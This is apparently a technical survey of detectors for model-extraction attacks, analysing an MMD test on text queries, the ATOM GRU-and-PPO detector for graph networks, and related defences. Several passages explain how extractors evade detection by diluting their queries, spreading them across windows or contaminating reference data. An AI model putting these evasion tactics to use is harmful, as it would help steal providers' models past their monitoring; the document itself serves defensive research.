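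A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of ordinary windows, but the test flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the test averages 20. The average varies less than a single comparison, so it rarely reaches the threshold. With only one reference batch per window, and so no averaging, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

The figure of 0.3% is also less precise than it looks, because it rests on about six alarms in 2,100 windows (50 windows from each of 14 sets of ordinary queries, repeated with three random seeds). Many of these windows probably share queries, because Liu and colleagues sampled them from the same held-out pools. The rate is also per window rather than per customer, so a business that sends 150,000 queries, enough to fill 100 windows of 1,500, would have an average of 0.3 false alarms.

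#### Results with pure and mixed traffic

Liu and colleagues paired extraction queries with ordinary ones in fourteen ways. In one pairing, the extraction queries were generated medical questions and the ordinary queries were medical questions from real chatbot users. In another, both were reading-comprehension questions, but the extraction queries were wrapped in an extraction template. In the other twelve, the extraction queries were text taken or built from Wikipedia, sometimes by the method Krishna and colleagues used, and the ordinary queries came from tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering.

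The table gives the percentage of 1,500-query windows that each method flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs. Liu and colleagues adapted the older detectors to use the same embeddings and to calibrate on the same ordinary data. "Mahalanobis" is the rival method from the previous section, which averages the queries' distances from ordinary traffic.

| Method | Ordinary traffic only | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | 100% extraction |
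|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The Mahalanobis method detected more of the windows in which 5% of the queries were for extraction, but it also flagged far more ordinary windows. The comparison would be fairer if both methods had the same false-positive rate.

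Results varied widely around the 59.0% average. At a 5% share, the test caught every window with template-wrapped questions, which are easy to recognise. It caught 4% of windows when the extractor sent Wikipedia text to a question-answering service. On the pair of medical question sets, which is probably the closest to a real attack on a chatbot, the test caught an average of 47% of windows at a 5% share, though the result varied greatly between random seeds. At a 10% share, it caught every window in that pair.

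#### Why dilution is so effective

The formula explains why detection falls so quickly. MMD measures the distance between the average positions of two groups, in a space that the kernel defines. If a share ρ of a window consists of extraction queries, the window's average moves only the fraction ρ of the way from ordinary traffic to pure extraction traffic. Because the statistic is a squared distance,

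expected MMD² = ρ² × (MMD² for pure extraction traffic).

The signal falls to 1/100 of its full strength at a 10% share and to 1/400 at 5%. The random scatter of the statistic for ordinary windows shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the provider needs about four times as many queries to detect half the share equally well.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of window size on five of the fourteen pairs:

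| Window size | Detected at 5% extraction | Detected at 10% extraction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 queries | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 74.4% | 93.6% |

When only five of the 100 queries in a window (5%) serve the extraction, the test almost never detects them. When at least half the window came from an extractor, the detection rate stayed near 100% even with small windows. A user who only extracts is therefore easy to catch in these experiments, after perhaps 100 queries. Even 1,500 queries are fewer than a quarter of the number Krishna and colleagues needed for their surrogate with 89.6% accuracy.

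### PRADA and SEAT on text

The adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT in the table work better than the originals. When Liu and colleagues applied the original scoring rules to text, PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of extractors, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of extractors.

One reason is that both methods flag deviations in only one direction. PRADA flags users whose query distances are less normally distributed than those of ordinary users, and SEAT flags users who send more similar pairs. On text, extractors can deviate in the opposite direction. An extractor who draws on varied Wikipedia sentences may send fewer similar queries than a customer who submits one film review after another. The adapted SEAT caught 64% of pure extraction windows when it flagged only an excess of similar pairs, and all of them when it also flagged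 a shortage.

A query pattern that suggests extraction on one service may suggest ordinary use on another, so sequence detectors also need ordinary traffic from the service they protect.

### When the reference data contain extraction queries

To calibrate on ordinary traffic, the provider has to know which past traffic was ordinary. If someone was already extracting the model, the reference pool may include some of their queries. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding extraction queries to the pool and recalculating the threshold. The table shows the percentage of windows the test then flagged in one run over all fourteen pairs.

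| Extraction queries in the reference pool | Ordinary windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

At 1% contamination, the test missed many more of the windows in which extraction queries were heavily diluted. At 5% contamination, it flagged most ordinary windows but almost none of the windows in which 5% of the queries were extraction queries.

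If the reference pool contains a share c of extraction queries and the window a share ρ, the expected discrepancy is proportional to (ρ − c)², so only the size of the gap between the shares matters. The detection rates fit this pattern. A gap of five percentage points gave rates between 57% and 63% in all four cases, whether the window contained more extraction queries than the pool or fewer. With a gap of ten points, the rates were 90% and 94%. When the shares were equal, the test flagged almost nothing, because the extractor's activity had become part of what counted as normal.

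A provider could therefore investigate its ordinary customers and miss the extractor. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of ordinary queries and controlling what is added later. This matters most when a service's traffic changes over time, because the provider has to keep updating its reference data.

### What a sequence detector must beat

Every term in the MMD formula is a sum over all pairs of queries, so shuffling the queries in a window doesn't change the score. The test would give both ten-query histories in the two-topic example the same score.

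Order still matters a little when the provider divides a history into windows. If an extractor sends 150 extraction queries within one window of 1,500, they make up 10% of it, and the test will usually catch them. If the same 150 queries are spread evenly over ten windows, they make up 1% of each, and the signal in each window is a hundredth as strong. Dividing the history this way captures roughly when the queries arrived, but not how one query led to the next.

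When an account sends only extraction queries and their content differs from ordinary traffic, HODA and the MMD test already catch nearly all extractors within about 100 queries, so a sequence detector has little room to improve. It could be useful if it needed far fewer queries, kept the false-positive rate well below 0.3%, or recognised an extractor whose queries cover the same subjects as everyone else's. There is more room to improve when an account mixes extraction queries with ordinary ones. On windows of 1,500 queries with a 5% extraction share, a sequence detector would have to beat 59.0% detection at a 0.3% false-positive rate. On windows of 100, the detection rate to beat is close to zero.

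Liu and colleagues' data can't show whether order would help, however, because they built each window by sampling queries from datasets, which made the order random for ordinary users and extractors alike. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also gave their simulated ordinary users randomly chosen images. Real customers ask follow-up questions, rephrase failed requests and return to unfinished work, and active learners choose queries in response to earlier answers. An experiment to measure the value of order has to preserve these sequences and compare the sequence detector with a strong order-free one on the same histories. Beating PRADA alone would not show that order helps, since a test that ignores order already beats it easily on text.

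## How does a sequence model read a query history?

ATOM, which Cheng and colleagues published in March 2025, is the clearest example of a sequence detector for model extraction. It reads a user's queries one at a time, updating a small memory and giving a new verdict after each. It protects graph neural networks, so the queries are nodes in a graph instead of sentences or photographs.

### What a query to a graph model reveals

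A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations, and each paper comes with a list of the words it uses. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Each layer of the network computes

h_v^(l+1) = φ(COMBINE(h_v^(l), f({h_u^(l) : u ∈ N(v)}))),

where h_v^(l) is the embedding of node v in layer l, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, f merges their embeddings into one, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's embedding depends on everything within two steps of it. The victim models in ATOM's experiments have two layers.

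A user asks about one node, receives its predicted label, and can also see the node's one-hop subgraph, which consists of the node, its neighbours, the edges among them and all their features. The service keeps using the graph on which it trained the model, which is called the transductive setting, so every node a user can query was already in the training graph. A test for unfamiliar inputs, which caught most extractors in the photograph experiments, therefore has little to detect here.

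An extractor can also use the subgraph to choose which node to query next. Cheng and colleagues had no records of real attacks, so they simulated extractors with three active-learning algorithms. AGE gives higher scores to nodes that are central, typical of their surroundings and hard for the model to classify. GRAIN selects a varied set of nodes whose influence spreads widely through the graph. IGP selects nodes whose labels would most change the uncertainty about their neighbours. The first two produce histories sorted from the highest score to the lowest. Since AGE's score includes centrality, its histories probably start among well-connected nodes and move towards less connected ones.

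### Turning a node into numbers

ATOM represents each query by averaging the victim model's embeddings of all the nodes in the one-hop subgraph. It then multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the queried node's position in the graph:

e_T = S(log p_T / log p_max) × (1/|V_T|) Σ_{v ∈ V_T} h_v.

Here V_T is the set of nodes in the subgraph, p_T is the k-core value of the queried node, and p_max is the highest k-core value in the graph.

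The k-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than k remaining neighbours. A node's k-core value is the largest k for which it survives. If three papers all cite one another and a fourth is connected only to the first, the fourth has a k-core value of 1 and the other three have a value of 2. A node with many neighbours can have a low k-core value. For example, a hub with 99 neighbours that have no other connections has a value of 1, because all the neighbours are deleted when k is 2, which leaves the hub with none.

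The scaling function is

S(x) = 1 + 2λ(σ(λx) − 0.5), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where λ controls how much the position matters. Suppose λ = 1, the highest k-core value is 16 and the queried node's value is 4. Then x = log 4 / log 16 = 0.5, halfway up the logarithmic scale, and the factor is 1 + 2(0.6225 − 0.5) ≈ 1.245. A node with the highest value gets a factor of 1.462, and a node with a value of 1 gets a factor of 1.

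Cheng and colleagues give the range of S as 1 − λ to 1 + λ, but any node with a neighbour has a k-core value of at least 1, so x is never negative and the factor never falls below 1. The factor changes only the length of the embedding, so if a well-connected node and a poorly connected one have averages that point in the same direction, the network can't always distinguish the effect of a high k-core value from that of a large average.

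Averaging also loses some detail. If a node has 99 neighbours, its own embedding makes up 1% of the average. But neighbouring nodes often share some neighbours, so the average should change gradually when a user moves along the edges of the graph and abruptly when the user jumps around.

### Measuring the change between queries

ATOM calculates this change directly:

Δ_T = e_T − e_{T−1}, with e_0 = 0.

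The changes between consecutive embeddings depend on the order of the queries, unlike the average embedding. Suppose each embedding is a single number. The history 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 has changes of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The same queries in the order 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.0 have changes of 0.8, −0.7 and 0.8.

A fusion gate then mixes the change with the embedding itself:

g_T = σ(W_g [Δ_T, e_T] + b_g),

x_T = g_T ⊙ Δ_T + (1 − g_T) ⊙ e_T.

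The network learns the weights W_g and b_g during training. Each entry of g_T lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. As an entry of g_T rises from near 0 to near 1, the output shifts from mostly the current query to mostly the change.

Suppose the average over a subgraph is 0.8. With the factor of 1.245 from above, the query's embedding is about 1.0. If the previous embedding was 0.9 and the gate is 0.8, the input to the next stage is

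0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28.

If the previous embedding was 0.1, the same query produces

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.92.

A trained gate would probably take different values in the two cases, because it depends on the change. Substituting the definition of Δ_T gives a simpler way to see what it does:

x_T = e_T − g_T ⊙ e_{T−1}.

The gate decides how much of the previous query to subtract from the current one.

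ATOM's subtraction adds no information, since a network that receives every embedding could learn to calculate the changes itself. But it means the network doesn't have to keep the previous embedding in its limited memory to calculate them.

The design makes the input sensitive to which queries count as consecutive. If a user sends an unrelated query with embedding 0.1 between the queries at 0.9 and 1.0, the input for the last one rises from 0.28 to 0.92. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes a similar problem in detecting attacks on computer networks. It compares three ways of feeding traffic to the same model: as single connections, in fixed time windows, and in sequences that keep related activity together. The time windows often split an attack or mixed it with unrelated traffic. The sequences of related activity improved detection without a larger model. An API account shared by several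 programs would have the same problem, since neighbouring queries in its history might belong to different tasks.

### Keeping a memory of the history

The input x_T goes into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that keeps a list of numbers as its memory, or hidden state, and updates it after every query. A standard GRU first calculates a candidate memory c_T from the new input and the old memory. An update gate z_T, again with entries between 0 and 1, then decides how much to replace:

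s_T = (1 − z_T) ⊙ s_{T−1} + z_T ⊙ c_T.

If a memory entry is 0.8, the candidate is −0.4 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. If the gate stayed at 0.1, only 12% of an old value would remain after 20 queries. The network can learn to close the gate for uninformative queries and open it for those that matter.

In the two-topic example, frequent switches of topic are evidence of extraction. If topic A has embedding 0 and topic B has embedding 1, the change Δ_T is 0 when the topic stays the same and 1 or −1 when it switches, so the GRU's input contains all the information needed to detect frequent switches.

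But a standard GRU can't add up this evidence indefinitely. Each update averages the old memory with a candidate between −1 and 1, so the memory stays within those limits. The GRU is better suited to tracking how often the user has switched recently than to keeping a total. This loses some evidence against someone who extracts steadily from the start, but it should help against patient extractors, because the evidence of innocence from their earlier, normal queries fades.

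#### Feeding back the last verdict

ATOM makes one more change to the GRU. After each query, the detector estimates the probabilities that the user is an extractor and an ordinary user. A decision module trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, produces these estimates. ATOM turns the previous pair of probabilities, p_{T−1}, into a matrix and multiplies the updated memory by it:

m_{T−1} = W_a p_{T−1} + b_a,

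s_T = [(1 − z_T) ⊙ s_{T−1} + z_T ⊙ c_T]ᵀ m_{T−1}.

The network also learns W_a and b_a. For example, if the memory is a single number and the learned multiplier is 0.8 + 0.4p, where p is the previous probability of "extractor", an updated memory of 0.5 becomes 0.58 when p is 90% and 0.42 when p is 10%. The same new query therefore affects the memory differently depending on the previous probability.

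This feedback contains no new evidence about the user, because the detector calculated the probabilities from the same history. Cheng and colleagues describe the matrix as a kind of normalisation that reduces unstable fluctuations and helps training converge. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't limit the size of the matrix, so the memory can leave the range from −1 to 1. If a larger memory also pushed the next verdict towards suspicion, an early mistake could reinforce itself.

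For each user, the provider has to store only the latest embedding, the memory and the last probabilities between queries. The storage needed doesn't grow with the length of the history, whereas a test that compares all pairs of queries in a window has to keep the whole window.

### Does the theory support the design?

Cheng and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the k-core factor and the differences between queries. It starts from dominating sets, which are sets of nodes where every node outside the set has a neighbour inside it. Each query reveals a node and its neighbours, so a user who has queried every node in a dominating set has seen the entire graph.

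Each node in the model has a weight that can represent its cost or importance. Ordinary users try to cover the nodes they need at low cost. Extractors try to collect high-weight nodes while covering little of the graph to avoid detection.

The assumption about extractors is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. GRAIN, one of the three simulated attacks, is designed to select varied nodes with wide influence. Cheng and colleagues also conclude from their first theorem that better coverage could improve an attack.

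#### The bound on coverage

Part of that theorem limits the share β of nodes that a user can cover with a set D of queried nodes:

β ≤ |D| × δ / n,

where n is the number of nodes in the graph and δ is the smallest number of neighbours that any node in D has. The hub with 99 otherwise unconnected neighbours is a counterexample. A user who queries the hub and one of its neighbours has seen all 100 nodes, so β is 100%. The smallest number of neighbours is 1, so the theorem puts the limit at 2 × 1/100, or 2%.

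Using the largest number of neighbours, d_max, would give a correct limit,

β ≤ |D| × (d_max + 1) / n,

but it would no longer support the argument about the smallest. There is a simpler reason to consider k-core values. A node with a k-core value of k has at least k neighbours, so querying it reveals at least k + 1 nodes. Whether extractors choose such nodes more often than ordinary users do is a question for experiments.

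#### The argument about differences

Cheng and colleagues then consider how quickly the total weight of the uncovered nodes falls. Let a be the reduction per added node at one step and b the reduction per added node at the next. They call a the first-order difference and |a − b| the second-order difference, and they want to show when |a − b| is at least as large as a.

Their proof finds a lower bound for a and an upper bound for b,

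a ≥ L and b ≤ U,

and concludes that |a − b| ≥ |L − U|. This follows only if L is at least as large as U. If L = 1 and U = 5, for example, a and b could both be 3. The difference between them would then be 0, although the claimed bound says it must be at least 4.

The final theorem escapes this problem because its condition makes L larger than U. Unfortunately, the condition also conflicts with an earlier result in the paper, which gives an upper bound for a:

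a ≤ M.

In these symbols, the theorem's condition implies L > M + U. Since a is at least L and U is not negative, a would have to be greater than M, which the earlier result rules out. No query history can meet the condition, so the theorem never applies under its own assumptions and can't show when second-order differences matter.

Even a correct version would not describe what ATOM does. The paper says that Δ_T = e_T − e_{T−1} is a second-order difference, but it is a first difference of the embeddings. A second difference would be

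e_T − 2e_{T−1} + e_{T−2}.

For embeddings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the first differences are both 0.4 and the second difference is 0. ATOM's fusion gate receives only the embedding and its first difference. The GRU could learn to compare successive changes, but ATOM doesn't calculate the second difference for it. The theory also concerns the weights of uncovered nodes, and Cheng and colleagues don't show that the embeddings follow these weights, so the support for using differences comes from the experiments.

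#### A probability model for ordinary users

The paper's appendix comes closer to the likelihood ratio that an ideal detector would calculate. It models ordinary users' behaviour as a random walk over lists of past queries, in which short moves through the graph are more likely than long ones. Within a list, the probability of moving from one query to another at distance d is proportional to e^(−λd), where this λ is a separate constant that sets how strongly distance matters.

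Suppose λ = 1 and a user is at the first of three nodes in a list, so the distances to the nodes are 0, 1 and 2. The user then repeats the same query with probability 67%, moves to the second node with probability 24%, and to the third with probability 9%. The most normal behaviour in this model is to keep asking the same question, which seems unrealistic for paying customers.

Multiplying such probabilities along a history estimates how likely an ordinary user is to produce it. A likelihood ratio also needs a model of extractors, which the appendix doesn't supply. The GRU learns from labelled examples, and ATOM's formulas don't use the random walk.

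### How other models would read the same history

A GRU is one of several networks that can process a sequence, and they differ mainly in how they connect a query with earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues compared ATOM with versions that replace its GRU with other sequence models. They also tested a simple network that receives only the mean and maximum of the features over the whole history, so it ignores the order of the queries.

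A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a close relative of the GRU. It has separate gates for keeping old memory and adding new information:

memory_T = f_T ⊙ memory_{T−1} + i_T ⊙ candidate_T.

With both gates fully open, the LSTM adds each new value to the old total instead of averaging them. It could therefore keep a running sum of evidence in the two-topic example, as the likelihood-ratio test does. But it would then be as slow as that test to catch patient extractors, unless it learned to forget old evidence.

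A Transformer's attention mechanism compares queries directly and calculates how much each should influence the others. It can therefore use query 5 when processing query 300, without carrying that information through 295 updates to a memory. This could help it recognise an extractor who returns to the same region of the graph after many queries elsewhere.

Attention by itself ignores order. If a Transformer averages its results over all queries, shuffling the history doesn't change the average. To tell the first query from the last, the model has to add a code for each query's position. Cheng and colleagues used sine waves for this code in their Transformer version. Attention also takes more computation than a GRU because it compares every query with every query. For a history of 400 queries, that means 160,000 ordered pairs, while a GRU makes 400 updates.

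*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) applies all three types to windows of 20 network connections. The GRU has about 39,600 adjustable parameters, and an LSTM with the same layout has 51,900, mostly because an LSTM uses four sets of internal weights where a GRU uses three. The main Transformer has about 320,000. The study also includes a smaller Transformer, with about 70,000, to check whether the main one is larger than the information in the sequences warrants. The same concern applies to query histories, because labelled attacks are scarce and a large model can memorise a small training set instead of learning a general pattern.

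Cheng and colleagues also tried models designed for time series, such as measurements of temperature or electricity use. Autoformer and TimesNet look for recurring cycles. PatchTST divides the series into segments and relates them to one another. Informer reduces computation by concentrating on some of the possible comparisons between points in the series. Cycles could reveal a script that repeatedly works through the same list of prompt templates. An extractor that uses active learning has less reason to query in cycles, because it chooses each query based on what it still needs to learn.

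*SafeDream* (2026) compares a Transformer, a GRU and a simple network on a related task, detecting users who try over several turns to make a chatbot break its rules. The ordinary conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the models could not detect attackers by topic alone. The table shows each model's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Turns in order | Turns shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|
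| Transformer | 0.908 | 0.633 |
| GRU | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| Simple network, each turn separately | 0.517 | 0.410 |

The two sequence models did much better than the simple network, and both lost most of their advantage over chance when the turns were shuffled. This is good evidence that they used the order. It doesn't establish how much the order helps, because a model trained on ordered conversations may also do worse on shuffled ones just because they are unfamiliar. The simple network's score fell too, even though it processes each turn separately and should depend little on order. Training a second set of models on shuffled conversations would give a fairer comparison.

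### Are there other sequence detectors?

Few defences against model extraction use a sequence model to read a user's query history. Among recent defences that keep a record of the user, most pool the queries or summarise them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) names only PRADA and D-ADD as examples of defences that monitor a user's query patterns, and neither uses a sequence model.

*ADAGE* (2025), like ATOM, protects graph neural networks. It divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, measures how widely a user's queries range across them, and adjusts the noise it adds to its answers accordingly. This measure uses the query history but doesn't require the order of the queries.

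*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that ADAGE can't respond until it has seen enough queries, so an extractor can use the early answers. The same objection applies to ATOM. The paper's own method keeps no history and distorts the answer whenever an input graph looks unlike the training data. That avoids the delay, but it relies on extractors sending unfamiliar inputs, which they don't do in ATOM's setting, where everyone asks about nodes from the training graph.

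*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve defences for graph models, none of them sequence detectors. It tests three methods that respond to suspicious queries, including PRADA, but not ATOM, although two of its authors had also worked on ATOM. It lists sequential defences among the settings that remain open.

The situation is similar for language models. ATOM's senior author later worked with Liu and colleagues on their test for text, which ignores query order. The test can be applied to one account, a group of accounts or all the traffic in a short period. A sequence detector is less flexible, because it needs queries that are grouped correctly and in the order they arrived.

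*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes a detector that judges one session at a time. Lee argues that a single request contains almost no information, while a summary of an account's whole history would hide when an attack begins. The detector uses decision trees that receive summary statistics for each session, including how much the time between requests varies and how much new subject matter the session covers. Lee's simulation assumes that the time between requests typically varies by about 8 seconds in a distillation session and 45 seconds in a heavy user's session. These figures are not measurements of real extractors. The statistics retain some information about timing and progress, but the trees don't receive the queries in sequence.

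AdvGuard, a detector for a related problem, keeps more of the structure (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*). It tries to stop users from extracting a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. AdvGuard links each new query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities within each linked group. If a group's total is unusually high, a graph neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session. This stage needs a group of at least 30 queries, so until then AdvGuard relies on a classifier that judges each query alone. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary queries, it detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. But Nayan and colleagues shuffled these mixed streams,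 so the results don't show that the original order helped. They suggest the method could extend to model extraction. It might catch someone who sends many variations of one prompt, but an active learner who avoids similar queries would leave few links to examine.

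## What does reinforcement learning add?

After each query, ATOM's recurrent network encodes the query history as a list of numbers, and a decision module uses those numbers to label the user an "extractor" or an "ordinary user". Cheng and colleagues trained this module with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that bring higher rewards. The situation in which the program acts is called the state, and the rule that gives each action a probability in each state is called the policy. In ATOM, the state is the encoded history, the action is the choice of label, and the reward depends on whether the label is correct.

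### How ATOM rewards a verdict

The reward has four weights:

| | The user is an extractor | The user is ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdict "extractor" | +w_TP | −w_FP |
| Verdict "ordinary user" | −w_FN | +w_TN |

The weight for missing an extractor, w_FN, must be the largest of the four. If the detector flags nearly everyone or nearly no one, it receives a penalty of −p instead, where p is larger than w_FN. Cheng and colleagues give no values for the weights and no cut-off for "nearly everyone".

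For illustration, let w_TP, w_TN and w_FP be 1, w_FN be 2 and p be 3. Suppose an extractor sends five queries and the detector becomes suspicious at the third:

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict | ordinary | ordinary | extractor | extractor | extractor | |
| Reward | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Flagging the extractor from the start would have scored 5 points, and never flagging them would have scored −10. Each query of delay lowers the total by 3. For an ordinary user, one false alarm in five queries lowers the total from 5 to 3.

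The penalty keeps the detector from giving every user the same verdict. If half the users in the training data are extractors, flagging everyone earns an average reward of 0 per verdict with these weights, and flagging no one earns −0.5. A detector that can't yet tell the groups apart would therefore learn to flag everyone.

The same penalty could do harm on a live service. If 1% of accounts belong to extractors, a perfect detector calls 99% of users ordinary. If 99% counts as "nearly everyone", the detector earns −3 per verdict instead of +1, and it could avoid the penalty only by flagging innocent customers.

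### Proximal policy optimisation

ATOM adjusts its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO compares the reward that follows an action with the reward predicted by a second estimator, the critic. The difference is the action's advantage, Â. If the critic predicted −0.8 and the verdict received a reward of 1, the advantage is 1.8.

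The simplest methods of this kind adjust the network's parameters θ to increase the average of

log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Â_t,

where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t. This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But the sampled actions came from the policy as it was before the update. If the program reuses them for many updates, the policy can change so much that the samples no longer describe its behaviour, and its performance can collapse.

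PPO therefore keeps track of how much the probability of each sampled action has changed:

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

It then maximises the average of

min( r_t(θ) Â_t, clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. A typical value for ε is 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave "extractor" a probability of 40%, and this verdict had an advantage of 1.8. Raising the probability to 48% makes the ratio 1.2 and increases this term from 1.8 to 2.16. Raising it to 60% would make the ratio 1.5, but clipping would keep the term at 2.16, so this sample provides no incentive to go above 48%. If an update mistakenly lowers the probability to 20%, the term falls to 0.9. The term isn't clipped in this case, so later updates can correct the mistake.

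Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on changes to the policy.

### How does this differ from supervised training?

In ATOM's experiments, the users' queries were fixed in advance, so a verdict could not change the next query the way a robot's movement changes the position from which it makes its next move. A verdict could affect later steps only through the feedback matrix. Even there, ATOM feeds back the probabilities, not the verdict drawn from them, so ordinary supervised training could handle this connection too.

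Supervised training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on labelled examples. ATOM also needs labels to calculate its rewards, and each label reveals what both verdicts would earn. If the detector flags an extractor with probability π, the expected reward for that step is

π w_TP − (1 − π) w_FN = (w_TP + w_FN) π − w_FN.

A program can calculate this directly and adjust the network to increase it. PPO instead draws a verdict at random and learns from the reward it receives. It normally also credits the verdict with some later rewards, which mostly adds noise when the verdict didn't influence them.

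Apart from the penalty and the feedback, then, ATOM's objective is the same as supervised training with unequal error costs. If b is the probability that a user with a given history is an extractor, flagging the user earns more than not flagging them when

b > (w_TN + w_FP) / (w_TP + w_TN + w_FP + w_FN).

With the illustrative weights, the cut-off is 40%. Any classifier that estimates b accurately could apply the same rule, and the provider could change those weights without retraining the classifier.

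Making w_FN the largest weight doesn't guarantee a detector that flags readily. With w_TP = 0.1, w_TN = w_FP = 1 and w_FN = 1.1, the formula gives a cut-off of 62.5%.

The network can still learn differently under the two methods. Supervised training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability given to the correct answer. If that probability is 1%, cross-entropy pushes the network's raw output towards the correct answer about 100 times as strongly as the expected reward does, when both objectives are weighted equally. Maximising the reward therefore corrects confident mistakes more slowly. This could help if some training labels are wrong, but it could make an unfamiliar kind of extractor harder to learn.

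Cheng and colleagues didn't measure which effect matters more. Their three ablations removed or simplified the modified GRU, the k-core factor and the feedback matrix one at a time, but none replaced PPO with supervised training. The versions with an LSTM or a Transformer changed only the sequence network, and time-series models such as TimesNet differ from ATOM in too many ways to isolate the effect of PPO. A fair test would keep ATOM's embeddings, GRU and training histories and replace PPO with a weighted cross-entropy loss. Without that test, it is unclear how much of ATOM's performance comes from reinforcement learning.

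### Can a learned policy keep up with new attacks?

Cheng and colleagues chose PPO because fixed rules can't adapt to new attack strategies, whereas a learned policy can continue to improve. But further training needs rewards, which depend on each user's true label, and a provider seldom knows that label. A provider with new labels could also use them to update a supervised classifier. ATOM's experiments didn't test continued learning, since Cheng and colleagues trained on 70% of the histories from each dataset, validated on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%.

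Some evidence comes from a related problem, early classification, in which a program reads a series of measurements and decides at each point whether to wait or to name its class. In *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) trained several programs and then changed the data over 100 rounds. In each round, the programs could learn from 500 new labelled series. DQeND and EARLIEST use reinforcement learning, while ELECTS minimises a loss that combines errors and delay. The table shows each program's total cost, averaged over five runs.

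| Change in the data | DQeND | EARLIEST | ELECTS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Informative pattern gradually moves later | 16.2 | 20.5 | 17.3 |
| Noise gradually increases | 36.2 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| Informative pattern suddenly moves later | 18.9 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Classes are repeatedly redefined | 33.0 | 32.4 | 25.8 |

DQeND had the lowest cost in three of the four cases, but its lead over ELECTS in the first was smaller than the variation between runs. ELECTS did best in the remaining case, where the classes were redefined so that patterns from one class suddenly belonged to the other. This case is probably the closest match to a new extraction method that resembles what used to be ordinary behaviour.

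The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because ELECTS learned from complete series, while the other two learned only from the part of each series before their decision. A provider that blocks an account would also miss the queries that would have followed.

Another drawback of continued learning is random exploration. DQeND chose a random action 5% of the time to discover better ones. With three actions available (wait, "extractor" and "ordinary user"), a detector that did the same would randomly label a user an extractor about once in 60 decisions. Few providers would accept that if flagged users lost access.

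### Choosing when to stop

Reinforcement learning has a clearer purpose when an action, such as blocking an account, changes what happens next. In ATOM, a false alarm carries the same penalty as any other wrong verdict on an ordinary user, and the detector can reverse it at the next query. But a customer whose account is wrongly blocked may not come back.

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) uses PPO for a similar decision in network security. The defender watches security alerts and login attempts and can cut off all outside access once, which stops any intrusion but also ends the service. It receives a reward of 10 for each step of normal service and 100 for stopping an intrusion. It loses 100 if it cuts off access before an intrusion begins, and a net 90 for each step that an intrusion continues.

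If an intrusion begins at the fifth step, stopping it at that step gives a reward of 4 × 10 + 100 = 140. Stopping two steps later gives 40 − 180 + 100 = −40, and stopping at the first step gives −100. In simulations, the learned policies came close to the best possible result. A rule that always stopped at the sixth step acted too early in half of the runs, and a rule that stopped at the first alert acted too early in 80%.

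Hammar and Stadler also proved that an optimal policy stops when the probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold, a rule similar in form to Wald's sequential test. A provider that can already estimate this probability well only needs to find the threshold, which it could do by trying different values on recorded histories. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the probability is hard to calculate. Hammar and Stadler's program received only running totals and the time, and it learned to stop with high probability after about 130 alerts.

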